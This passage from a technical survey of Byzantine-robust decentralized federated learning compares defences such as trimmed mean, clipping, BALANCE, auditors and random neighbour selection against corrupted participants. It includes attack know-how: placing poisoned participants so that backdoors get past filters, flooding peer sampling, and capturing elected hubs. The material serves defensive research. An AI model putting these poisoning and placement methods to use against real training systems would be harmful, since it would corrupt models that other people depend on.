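Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. A participant sorts its own value and its neighbours' values, drops the $q$ highest and the $q$ lowest, and averages the rest. If at most $q$ of the values are corrupted, the remaining values lie within the range of the honest ones. The participant therefore needs at least $2q+1$ values and a good estimate of how many of its neighbours are corrupted. A leaf of the star has only two values, so it can't trim anything.

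Clipping keeps every model but limits how far each one can pull. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, propose that participant $i$ compare each neighbour's model with its own and shorten any difference longer than a limit $\tau_i$:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathrm{clip}(\theta_j - \theta_i,\ \tau_i)$$

If corrupted neighbours have a combined weight of $b_i$ in the participant's average, they can move its model by at most $b_i\tau_i$ per round, whatever they send.

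A third kind of filter accepts or rejects whole models. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) proposes BALANCE, in which a participant accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to its own, with a limit that tightens during training. The participant then averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own.

### Surrounded on a ring

With filters like these, the harm depends heavily on how many of a participant's neighbours are corrupted. The local contamination rate $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest share of corrupted models in any honest participant's neighbourhood, counting the participant's own model in the total. The global contamination rate $\delta$ is the share of corrupted participants in the whole network.

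On the six-node ring with two corrupted participants, the global rate is always 1/3. Suppose the two corrupted participants always send the value 1, while the four honest ones start at 0 and don't train. Each honest participant uses trimmed mean with $q = 1$, so it drops the highest and lowest of three values and keeps the middle one.

| Corrupted pair | Local contamination | Honest participants that end at 1 |
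|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1/3 | none |
| Two edges apart | 2/3 | one of four |
| Opposite each other | 1/3 | none |

Under plain averaging, the opposite pair did the most harm. With the filter it does none, and only the pair two edges apart succeeds, because both neighbours of the honest participant between its members are corrupted. That participant can't pass the value on to other honest participants. The filter's drawback is that an opposite pair splits the honest participants into two pairs that can no longer learn from each other.

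He et al. call the overall share of corrupted participants irrelevant in this setting. They argue that the weight of corrupted participants in honest participants' averages matters instead, because an attacker can send a different message along every edge.

A single corrupted hub gains less influence from its many edges than it would under plain averaging. If each of its neighbours also has ten honest neighbours, they can all filter it out. Several corrupted hubs are more dangerous because together they make up a larger share of the same participants' neighbours, as in the earlier tests of Krum and the geometric median.

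A filter can fail well before corrupted models are in the majority. Syros and colleagues corrupted the six participants with the highest PageRank in their 60-node small-world graph and tried trimmed mean with $q = 1$, which removes one extreme value from each end. The backdoor still worked every time, and learning slowed down. By a rough estimate, honest participants had about one and a half corrupted neighbours on average, which means many had two or more, while the filter could remove only one value from each end.

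### Honest data that look corrupted

Filters can also do harm when nobody is corrupted. He et al. trained models on a dumbbell graph, which is two fully connected groups joined by a single edge. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. With trimmed mean, the geometric median or a third filter, the first group never got above 50% accuracy, so it had learned nothing about the other group's digits. Only one participant in each group received a model from the other group, and that model looked like an outlier among the models from the participant's own group.

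ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging in this test, because clipping slows the influence of unusual models without discarding them. Adding a second edge between the groups didn't help the other three filters. They only got past 50% when participants also averaged the received models in small random batches before filtering, which made unusual models stand out less.

On the dumbbell, the two groups evidently settled on different models that didn't combine well, even with IID data. On CIFAR-10, trimmed mean and the geometric median gave each group an average model with over 80% accuracy, but the average model over both groups scored below 30%.

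Peng and colleagues ask when this cost of filtering exceeds its benefit. Their corrupted participants have wrong labels but follow the protocol, so the harm each can do is limited. Two quantities describe the data:

- $\xi$ is the largest distance between any honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient. It is small for IID data and grows as participants' data become more different.
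- $A$ is the largest distance between any mislabelled participant's gradient and that same average.

The error is the squared length of the gradient of the honest participants' average loss, which would be zero at a minimum. After many rounds, its order of magnitude is

$$\text{best majority-following filter: } \delta_{\max}^2\,\xi^2 \qquad\qquad \text{plain averaging: } \delta^2 A^2$$

A filter is majority-following if it outputs the honest participants' model whenever they all send the same one and outnumber the rest. Trimmed mean meets this definition, and so do FABA and IOS, which repeatedly remove the model furthest from the current average. Clipping doesn't, because a clipped model still shifts the output slightly. Of these filters, IOS is the only one that Peng and colleagues show to achieve the order above, and they show it only when contamination is low and the honest participants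 are well connected.

With IID data, $\xi$ is close to zero, so the filter's error nearly vanishes while plain averaging keeps an error of $\delta^2 A^2$. With strongly non-IID data, $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size. For example, if each participant has images of only one digit, an honest participant's gradient is about as far from the average as that of a participant with mislabelled data. The error of plain averaging is then of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, and the two methods' errors differ only in their contamination rates.

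The proof of the filter's minimum error compares two cases in which every honest participant receives the same collection of models. In the first, all honest participants have the same label and a few corrupted ones have another. In the second, two honest participants have the unusual label and everyone else has the common one. A filter that follows the majority ignores the unusual label in both cases, which is right in the first but wrong in the second.

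This proof uses graphs in which all honest participants are neighbours of each other, so none of them can have a higher share of corrupted neighbours than the network as a whole. It doesn't cover graphs where the local share exceeds the global one, which are the graphs where averaging is supposed to perform better. For those, the argument relies on experiments and on the upper bound for plain averaging, which holds on any connected graph.

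Filtering also affects the honest participants' long-run weights. Peng and colleagues describe each filter as approximately averaging the honest models with a mixing matrix. For trimmed mean and FABA, this matrix needn't be doubly stochastic, which adds a term $\beta^2\xi^2$ to the upper bound on the error. Here $\beta$ measures how unequal the long-run weights are.

### One mislabelled participant in ten

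Peng and colleagues tested this with ten participants, one of which had flipped its labels, turning digit $b$ into $9-b$. In the strongly non-IID case, each participant had images of a single digit or, for CIFAR-100, of ten classes that no other participant had. Plain averaging used Metropolis weights. The global rate was 1/10 on all three graphs.

| Graph | Local rate | IID data | Mildly non-IID | Strongly non-IID |
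|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle (two linked, well-connected groups) | 1/9 | All methods close to training without an attack | FABA and IOS best | Averaging among the best |
| Line | at least 1/3 | All methods close to training without an attack | All methods worse | Averaging best, most filters far behind |
| Fan | 1/3 | Filters such as IOS ahead of averaging | Filters begin to decline | Averaging best |

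The fan is the most interesting of these networks for studying position, because the participant with mislabelled data is connected to all nine honest participants, who form a line. An attacker who ranked participants by degree, closeness or betweenness would choose this hub first. Yet with strongly non-IID data, plain averaging did better than every filter.

The weights help explain this. A Metropolis edge to a hub with nine neighbours has a weight of 1/10, so the hub's model makes up only a tenth of each honest participant's average. A filter that counts models equally treats the hub's model as one of three or four. It also tends to reject honest neighbours, who hold different digits, and on a line each rejection can cut a participant off from everyone further along.

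Under uniform neighbour averaging, the same hub would have 10/44 (23%) of the long-run weight instead of 10%. The result for the fan therefore depends on the doubly stochastic weights, and a corrupted hub can undermine them by giving its own model more weight than the rule prescribes.

On the two-castle graph, the rates of 1/9 and 1/10 are so close that the theory predicts an error only about 23% higher for the best filter than for averaging. The results are consistent with averaging having a small advantage at most. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the filters outperformed averaging with IID and mildly non-IID data. With strongly non-IID data, averaging came second to the geometric median. Averaging stayed among the top three when Peng and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled participants to two and three, or the network size to 20 and 30.

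The theory covers only limited corruption. If a participant may send anything, $A$ has no upper limit and the bound for plain averaging becomes useless. The graph stops affecting the bound only after many rounds, because another term in the bound depends on the mixing matrix and shrinks as training continues. The accuracy figures are for the average of all honest models, so they don't show whether participants close to the mislabelled one did worse.

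### How well connected honest participants must be

A low local contamination rate doesn't make a network safe if its honest participants are poorly connected. He and colleagues show this with two honest groups, A and B, joined by one edge. A corrupted participant has only two edges, one to each group. Everyone in A holds the value 0, and the honest participants want to find the average of all their values.

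Suppose first that everyone in B also holds 0, while the corrupted participant pretends to represent a third group whose members all hold 1. The correct average is 0. Now suppose that everyone in B holds 1 and the imaginary group holds 0, which makes the correct average 0.5. In both cases, group A sees one link to a group of zeros and one to a group of ones, so any answer it settles on is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. When the groups are large, this happens even though the corrupted participant touches only a tiny fraction of the network's edges.

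For ClippedGossip, He and colleagues prove a training error of order $\delta_{\max}\zeta^2/\gamma^2$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest combined weight, rather than share, of corrupted neighbours around an honest participant. $\zeta$ is the typical difference between honest gradients, and $\gamma$ is the spectral gap of the network once all corrupted participants are removed. In their averaging experiments, the error rose almost in proportion to $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$, but neither $\delta_{\max}$ nor $\gamma$ alone predicted it.

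A participant can't compute the clipping limit that this proof requires, because that would mean knowing which neighbours are honest. In practice, He and colleagues set the limit from the distances to a participant's closest neighbours, a rule their theory doesn't cover.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, 2024) work out how much corruption any such method can withstand. Let $b$ be the largest total weight of corrupted neighbours around any honest participant, and let $\mu_2$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest participants' network. The algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with each participant's total edge weight on the diagonal and the negative of each edge's weight off the diagonal. It is zero if the network is disconnected.

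A method counts as robust if one round brings the honest models closer, on average, to the honest participants' true average. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this from $b$ and $\mu_2$ alone once

$$2b \ge \mu_2$$

Their clipping rule works whenever $4b < \mu_2$, which is within a factor of two of this limit. A participant guarding against one corrupted neighbour finds the second-largest difference and clips any longer difference to that length. If its three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 10, the difference of length 10 is clipped to 2.

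In a complete graph with edges of weight 1, $\mu_2$ is the number of honest participants and $b$ is the number of corrupted ones. The limit then reduces to a classic result in distributed computing, that fewer than a third of all participants may be corrupted. The practical rule requires fewer than a fifth.

Sparse graphs do much worse. Unless all honest participants are neighbours of each other, $\mu_2$ with edges of weight 1 can't exceed the smallest number of honest neighbours that any of them has. With one corrupted participant, $b$ is 1, so every honest participant needs at least three honest neighbours for any guarantee of this kind to be possible, and at least five for the practical rule. Participants on a ring have only two neighbours each, so no such guarantee is possible there with even one corrupted participant. The graphs in Gabrielli and Tolomei's main placement tests, with four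 to five neighbours on average, don't meet the practical condition either.

Betweenness also matters again under this condition. A corrupted participant that links two groups may have very few neighbours, but the honest network can become disconnected without it. In the nine-node graph with two groups of four, corrupting the linking participant makes $\mu_2$ zero, whereas corrupting any other participant leaves the honest ones connected.

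A filter may still work on a particular graph above the limit. Gaucher and colleagues prove only that the filter fails on some graph with the same $b$ and $\mu_2$, and they note that other measures of a graph might allow better guarantees. Even below the limit, each round of filtering can add a little bias, and over many rounds the honest models may converge to a value further from the true average than their starting values were.

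They also tested an attack that finds the weakest division in the honest network and pushes the two sides apart. On handwritten digits, it damaged ClippedGossip, IOS and a trimming rule more than two established attacks did. Their own clipping rule held up well on an honest network with a high connectivity of 16.

### Moving four participants past a filter

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* reports that its backdoor attack succeeded 1% of the time against BALANCE on both a complete graph and an Erdős–Rényi random graph, compared with 100% against plain averaging. Against trimmed mean, the attack succeeded 1% of the time on the random graph but 58% on the complete one.

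Gabrielli and Tolomei then tested BALANCE with 20 participants, four of them corrupted. The attackers trained on images with a trigger. The graphs stayed the same. Gabrielli and Tolomei compared the attackers' placement from the original evaluation with one chosen using their set score, which adds up honest participants' exposure to the whole corrupted group.

| Graph | Backdoor success, original placement | Backdoor success, set-score placement |
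|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

Even the original placement gave 39.2% on the random graph, far above the 1% in the earlier evaluation, so position can't explain that difference, but the type of attack might. Under plain averaging, the earlier backdoor attack also raised the error on ordinary test images to 90%, which suggests that the corrupted models were far from the honest ones and easy to reject. Gabrielli and Tolomei's attackers only changed their training data, so their models probably looked much more normal.

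The filter was also quite permissive. A participant accepted a neighbour's model if

$$\|\theta_i - \theta_j\| \le 1.5\,e^{-0.5\,t/T}\,\|\theta_i\|$$

where $t$ is the current round and $T$ the total number of rounds. The limit falls from 1.5 times the length of the participant's own model to 0.91 times. A model made entirely of zeros is exactly one length away, so it would pass for the first 81% of training.

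Gabrielli and Tolomei found that BALANCE can make a backdoor more successful than plain averaging does. They suggest that filtering gives corrupted models that stay within the limit more influence relative to other neighbours' models. This could happen because each participant gave its own model a weight of 0.25 and divided the other 0.75 among the neighbours' models it accepted. On a ring, where each participant has two neighbours, a corrupted neighbour's model would get a weight of 0.375 if both were accepted and 0.75 if the honest one was rejected, compared with 1/3 under plain averaging.

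Local contamination can't explain the jump on the ring. The set-score search, which adds one participant at a time, would place the four corrupted participants five edges apart, so no honest participant would have more than one corrupted neighbour. The local rate would then be 1/3, the lowest possible for any placement on a ring. A low local rate helps only if the filter detects the corrupted models. If it lets them through, they spread much as they would under plain averaging, and spacing them out exposes more honest participants.

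This is also why the results don't conflict with those of Peng and colleagues. Both depend on filters that accept or reject a model based on its distance from others, regardless of whether its sender is honest. In the fan, filters rejected honest models because strongly non-IID data made them unusual. The data in the BALANCE test were IID, and the filter accepted backdoored models because they looked ordinary. The graph-independent bound for plain averaging concerns the honest participants' training error after many rounds. A backdoor can succeed without changing that error much, so the bound doesn't rule one out.

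Position also mattered when attackers tried to reduce accuracy by pushing all models in one direction. Over 300 rounds, they did little damage from their original positions, but the loss of accuracy kept growing when they attacked from the new ones.

### Clipping neighbours harder than oneself

A participant can at least trust its own training. Syros and colleagues use this in a defence that clips the update a participant receives from a neighbour more tightly than its own. An update $U$ is the change in a model since the previous round, and clipping it to a norm $C$ means replacing it with

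$$\frac{U}{\max(1,\ \|U\|/C)}$$

so that its length is never more than $C$.

No tested clipping norm worked well when every participant used the same one. At a norm of 0.05, the models didn't learn. At 0.25, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 40%, but accuracy also fell sharply. At 0.5 and 1, accuracy fell less, but the backdoor's success rate rose back towards 100%.

In one experiment, each honest participant clipped its neighbours' updates to a norm of 0.1 and its own to a norm of 1. Six of the 60 participants, chosen by PageRank, were corrupted. After 200 rounds, the backdoor's success rate was zero and accuracy was 96%. These limits can greatly reduce the share that corrupted neighbours contribute. Suppose two of a participant's twelve neighbours are corrupted and send updates ten times as long as the honest ones, which are all of equal length. Without clipping, the corrupted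 pair supplies 65% of the total length, counting the participant's own update. If every update reaches its limit under the two norms, the pair supplies 9%.

The same clipping limits apply to honest neighbours, so participants learn less from each other. With non-IID data and 5% of participants corrupted, the defence stopped the backdoor within 100 rounds but slowed learning further. On CIFAR-10, models needed about 50 rounds to reach a common starting point, and clipping during that time could prevent them from reaching it. Syros and colleagues therefore started clipping only afterwards. This contained the backdoor within 200 rounds but reduced accuracy, and tighter limits reduced it more. The attackers in this test didn't magnify their updates, however.

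Two-norm clipping limits how much each neighbour contributes, so a participant with many corrupted neighbours is still exposed. Syros and colleagues tested the defence only against attackers with high PageRank, so it is unclear whether attackers placed elsewhere would do more harm. They also leave open how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to the clipping.

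## Guarding central positions and changing the graph

Clipping and filtering work on the content of a model, regardless of its sender's position in the graph. Designers can also place checks at the most important positions, or keep changing the graph so that no position stays important.

### Where to put a few auditors

Testing a model thoroughly takes computing time, so Pan and Tang have only a few participants do it. These auditors feed a neighbour's model meaningless inputs, such as random words or checkerboards. A clean model should respond to these with low confidence, while a backdoored one may give the attacker's answer with high confidence. Auditors also add noise inside the model to see how much its predictions change, and look for neurons with extreme activations. The test inputs are private, which makes it harder for attackers to prepare for them.

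Each auditor keeps a trust score for every neighbour and averages only models from neighbours that score above 0.4. Ordinary participants test nothing. They give 50% of the weight in their average to their own model, 45% to the auditors among their neighbours and 5% to all their other neighbours. (Pan and Tang list only the three numbers, but they have to be group totals if the weights are to add up to one.)

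The published scoring rule looks too strict. An auditor measures how far each neighbour is from the median, in units of the typical distance, so about half of its neighbours score 1 or more on each test. A neighbour that scores 1 on all three tests gets a reward of $e^{-3}$, about 0.05. Trust starts at 0.5 and is a running average of these rewards, so many honest neighbours would soon fall below 0.4 unless trust changes very slowly.

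The scheme also needs every ordinary participant to have an auditor as a neighbour. Pan and Tang call a participant covered if it is an auditor or has one next to it, and they try to cover as many participants as possible with few auditors. Their method depends on the graph:

- On scale-free graphs, they rank participants by a mix of degree and betweenness, both computed from a participant's surroundings. They then choose auditors from the top of the ranking, skipping anyone who would cover nobody new.
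- On regular graphs, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, only coverage counts. A participant becomes an auditor if it would newly cover more participants than any of its neighbours would. This rule needs a way to break ties, because at the start everyone would cover equally many.
- For grids, they announce a strategy but neither describe nor test it.

In the nine-node graph of two groups and a link, an auditor at the link would cover only three participants, while auditors at its two neighbours would cover all nine. Those neighbours were also the most harmful pair to corrupt over five rounds.

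Pan and Tang tested the scheme with 20 participants, four of them auditors. With 30% of participants corrupted, the backdoor had these average success rates over three runs:

| Task and graph | Plain averaging | Auditors placed at random | Auditors placed by plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, scale-free | 59.4% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
| Text, regular | 75.4% | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Images, scale-free | 59.9% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
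| Images, regular | 72.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Accuracy on clean data stayed within two points of plain averaging for text and rose by about six points for images. Across runs with 10% and 20% of participants corrupted, planned placement did better than random placement in ten of twelve comparisons. Both exceptions were on the regular graph with images, where random placement was ahead by 0.8 and 3.2 points. With three runs and standard deviations of around five points, these two differences could easily be due to chance.

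Part of the advantage on scale-free graphs may come from keeping attackers off the hubs rather than from auditing. The auditors are assumed to be honest, so a hub held by an auditor can't be held by an attacker. If the auditors were placed at random, an attacker could end up on a hub. Separating the two effects would require fixing the attackers' positions and moving only the auditors.

The weights probably also account for much of the protection. Suppose a participant has four neighbours, two of them corrupted and one an auditor. Uniform averaging gives the corrupted pair 40% of the weight, while Pan and Tang's scheme gives them about 3%, before anyone has tested a model. A run in which auditors accept everything would show how much the tests add.

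Auditing also didn't always beat filters that every honest participant applied. On the regular graph with text data and 10% of participants corrupted, the trimmed mean filter held the backdoor to 4.2%, compared with 8.4% for planned auditors. With 30% corrupted, the backdoor reached 40.3% under trimmed mean, about twice as high as with the auditors.

### When an auditor is corrupted

Pan and Tang never consider a corrupted auditor, and in their tests fewer than half of any auditor's neighbours are corrupted. Yet their scheme makes auditors the most valuable participants to corrupt. In the four-neighbour example, the auditor gets 45% of the weight instead of 20%, and the participant that relies on it cannot check what the auditor sends. An attacker who knows the graph and the placement rule could also work out who the auditors are.

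Backup auditors would require many more participants to act as auditors. If 20 participants have four neighbours each, at least four must be auditors for every ordinary participant to have one as a neighbour. At least nine must be auditors for every ordinary participant to have three, so that two honest auditors could outvote a corrupted one.

Because attackers' choices are predictable, Piaseczny and colleagues suggest adding bait participants at the positions that a placement method would pick first. The bait would look honest but exchange no information with the others, so an attacker who took it over would gain nothing. They haven't tested this. The bait would probably only fool an attacker who chooses positions before training starts, since a participant that exchanges no models is easy to recognise once training begins.

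### New neighbours every round

If participants get new random neighbours every round, nobody stays central. *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) studies two ways to do this. Each round, either a coordinator draws a new graph in which everyone has $s$ neighbours, or each participant sends its model to $s$ others it picks at random.

In the coordinated version, an update has the following expected weight in its sender's own model after $t$ rounds, whoever sent it:

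$$\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\beta^t, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{s+1}\Big(1-\frac{s}{n-1}\Big)$$

With 96 participants and seven neighbours each, $\beta$ is 0.12, so the update is spread almost evenly after three rounds.

However, redrawing the graph each round takes away the hub's advantage mostly by giving everyone else the same reach, so a corrupted participant can still do harm from any position. On a fixed ring of 50 participants, a single corrupted participant has a cumulative exposure of 25.6 over 30 rounds. If everyone gets two new neighbours each round, this rises to 28.9, close to the 29.4 of a complete graph.

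Choosing new neighbours each round also doesn't stop a participant that ignores what its neighbours send. In the one-number example, suppose one of 96 participants always sends 1 while the others train towards 0 with a step size of 0.01 and seven new neighbours per round. The honest models settle at an average of 0.48.

The experiments of de Vos and colleagues had no attackers, so they measure only how well honest participants learn. They trained 96 participants with non-IID data on CIFAR-10 and recorded the best accuracy and how much data each participant sent to reach 64.32%, the best result on the fixed graph:

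| Graph | Best accuracy | Data sent to reach 64.32% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, seven neighbours | 64.3% | 7.0 GiB |
| Redrawn by a coordinator | 66.6% | 4.1 GiB |
| Redrawn by each participant | 66.1% | 4.4 GiB |
| Complete | 68.7% | 30.5 GiB |

Changing neighbours therefore made learning faster and less resource-intensive. The fixed graph had no hubs, so the comparison can't show what happens to knowledge that a hub would otherwise have spread.

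### Getting chosen too often

When participants choose whom to send their models to, a corrupted one can send its model to all 95 others instead of seven, which makes it a hub in every round. Letting receivers choose whom to ask for a model avoids this, but they then need a list of participants to choose from.

In large networks, participants build such lists by exchanging names with each other, which is called peer sampling. *SecureCyclon* (2023) explains that peer sampling protocols are vulnerable because they rely on everyone's cooperation. Corrupted participants can flood honest ones with the names of other corrupted participants, so that the honest ones end up with far more corrupted neighbours than random selection would give them.

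*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) counters this by having each participant remember every name it has ever received. The participant gives each name a random rank, which it redraws regularly, and picks the best-ranked names as neighbours. Repeating a name doesn't improve its rank, so flooding helps attackers only while some honest names are still missing from the participant's memory.

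Let $m$ be the number of corrupted participants, $h$ the number of honest ones and $c_0$ the number of honest names that a participant knows at the start. In the worst case, it knows all the corrupted names from the start. Belal and colleagues estimate that the expected corrupted share of its neighbours is then at most

$$\frac{m}{m + h - (h - c_0)\,e^{-\alpha t/h}}$$

after $t$ rounds, where $\alpha$ is the rate at which honest names arrive. With 300 participants, 20 neighbours each and 30 random names to start with, the limit for a network with 10% corrupted begins at 53%. It falls to 20% after ten rounds and 11% after fifty. With 30% corrupted, it begins at 81% and is still 42% after fifty rounds. Memory eventually brings corrupted participants back to their fair share, but never below it.

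The number of corrupted neighbours also varies by chance, so the filter needs a safety margin. Belal and colleagues give an example with 20 neighbours, of which two are expected to be corrupted. For 99.9% confidence that enough models are removed, their formula requires discarding 12. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives seven, so the formula discards more honest models than necessary.

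The experiments compared GRANITE with BASALT, an earlier protocol that limits the corrupted share only on average over many rounds. With 10% corrupted and the more forceful of two attacks, BASALT failed on handwritten digits even when the filter discarded six times the expected number of corrupted models, because the actual number was sometimes higher still. When the filter discarded all but one model, BASALT did nearly as well as GRANITE, with an F1 score (a measure of classification quality) of 91% against 93%. With 30% corrupted, BASALT failed even with this filter, while GRANITE kept learning. Under the subtler attack, all versions did well with 10% corrupted.

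GRANITE works only if the number of corrupted participants is known, and its guarantee doesn't cover attackers who invent identities. If attackers did invent them, a list that grows forever would fill up with false names. In *AUPE* (2026), trusted participants help correct the bias in peer sampling, so the correction again depends on keeping those participants safe.

### Elected hubs

Some networks are designed to have hubs because hubs spread information quickly. In the Elevator protocol, participants look at their neighbours' lists and connect to the names that appear most often, until a fixed number of hubs emerges. *LIFT* (Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election of ten hubs among 1,000 participants, in which corrupted participants answered every request with a list of each other's names.

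Corrupted participants who coordinated won 1.3 of the ten hub positions on average when they made up 1% of all participants. They began to dominate at about 2% and won all ten positions at 5%. Without coordination, corrupted participants won about one position at 5%. The protocol lets a small coordinated group make itself central, so an attacker doesn't need to find the participants who are already central.

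LIFT replaces the current hubs once, after 100 rounds. All honest participants feed the list of hubs into the same random number generator and connect to the participants it draws. When 5% of participants were corrupted, only 0.3 of the 9.6 remaining hubs were corrupted at the end. But attackers regained 3.2 of 7.8 hub positions when 10% were corrupted, and 4.2 of 6.7 when 15% were.

The abstract describes the random number generator as cryptographically secure, but the simulation used Java's ordinary one. The generator's starting value is also a weak point, since it comes from a list that the attackers may control. Legheraba and colleagues simulated only the network and trained no models, so the harm to learning is untested. It could be large in a learning system they mention, which is built on Elevator, because the hubs combine everyone's models.

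### Old maps and hidden graphs

An attacker who plans ahead needs a map of the graph, which can go out of date when participants or edges fail. Piaseczny and colleagues tested settings ranging from the mildest, where 10% of participants and 2% of edges failed, to the harshest, where 30% of participants and 20% of edges failed.

On geometric graphs, attackers who were spaced apart did more damage than randomly placed ones, but the difference shrank. Honest participants' final accuracy under the hybrid attack rose from 21.9% in the mildest setting to 27.6% in the harshest. In the second-harshest setting, plain spacing did more damage than the hybrid attack, with accuracies of 24.2% and 25.3% respectively. On sparse scale-free graphs, random attackers did more damage in most settings. Accuracy under the spaced attacks fell quickly and then partly recovered, possibly because some fragments of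 the graph no longer contained an attacker.

All failures happened at a single point, before the rest of training, so the test shows how much an outdated map of the network weakens an attack, but not what happens when neighbours change every round.

Keeping the graph secret is difficult because the models contain clues about who is connected. In one round of averaging on a ring, each participant averages its own model with those of its two neighbours. The resulting models of two neighbours have two of their three inputs in common. Participants two edges apart share one input, and those further apart share none. Someone who could compare everyone's models could therefore guess many of the edges, although similar data can also make models alike and continued averaging blurs the differences. A participant that receives only its neighbours' models would mostly learn about the part of the graph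 near it.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Models to Network Topologies*, propose an attack that infers the graph in peer-to-peer learning from traces that training leaves in the models. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025) argue that privacy research has protected gradients and models while overlooking the graph, which can help an attacker infer private information. Keeping the graph secret would only partly protect against planned placement, since Syros and colleagues' attacker did well after seeing a fifth of the graph. Secrecy also hinders defenders, because Metropolis weights and auditor placement both require participants to share information about the graph.

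### The price of equal positions

Metropolis weights remove the hub's long-run advantage but slow mixing. In the five-node star, disagreement between the leaves halves every round under uniform averaging, but only about every three rounds under Metropolis weights. A hub with rare and useful data loses its long-run advantage just as a corrupted hub does.

Adding edges also makes participants' positions more equal, but it uses more bandwidth. In de Vos and colleagues' experiments, participants with 14 random neighbours per round had each sent 15.1 GiB after 3,000 rounds, compared with 4.3 GiB for those with four. Extra neighbours also made learning faster, so the best number depends on how much traffic the network can carry.

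Choosing neighbours at random saves bandwidth but requires that any participant can reach any other. Radios with limited range can't meet this requirement, and neither can organisations that exchange models only with partners they have agreements with.

Changing neighbours also makes auditing harder, because a trust score needs repeated observations of the same participant. In a network of 96 with seven new neighbours per round, two participants meet only about once in 14 rounds. Pan and Tang's training run lasted 15 rounds, so an auditor would typically have checked each participant once. Auditors could share their scores, but they would then have to trust each other's reports.
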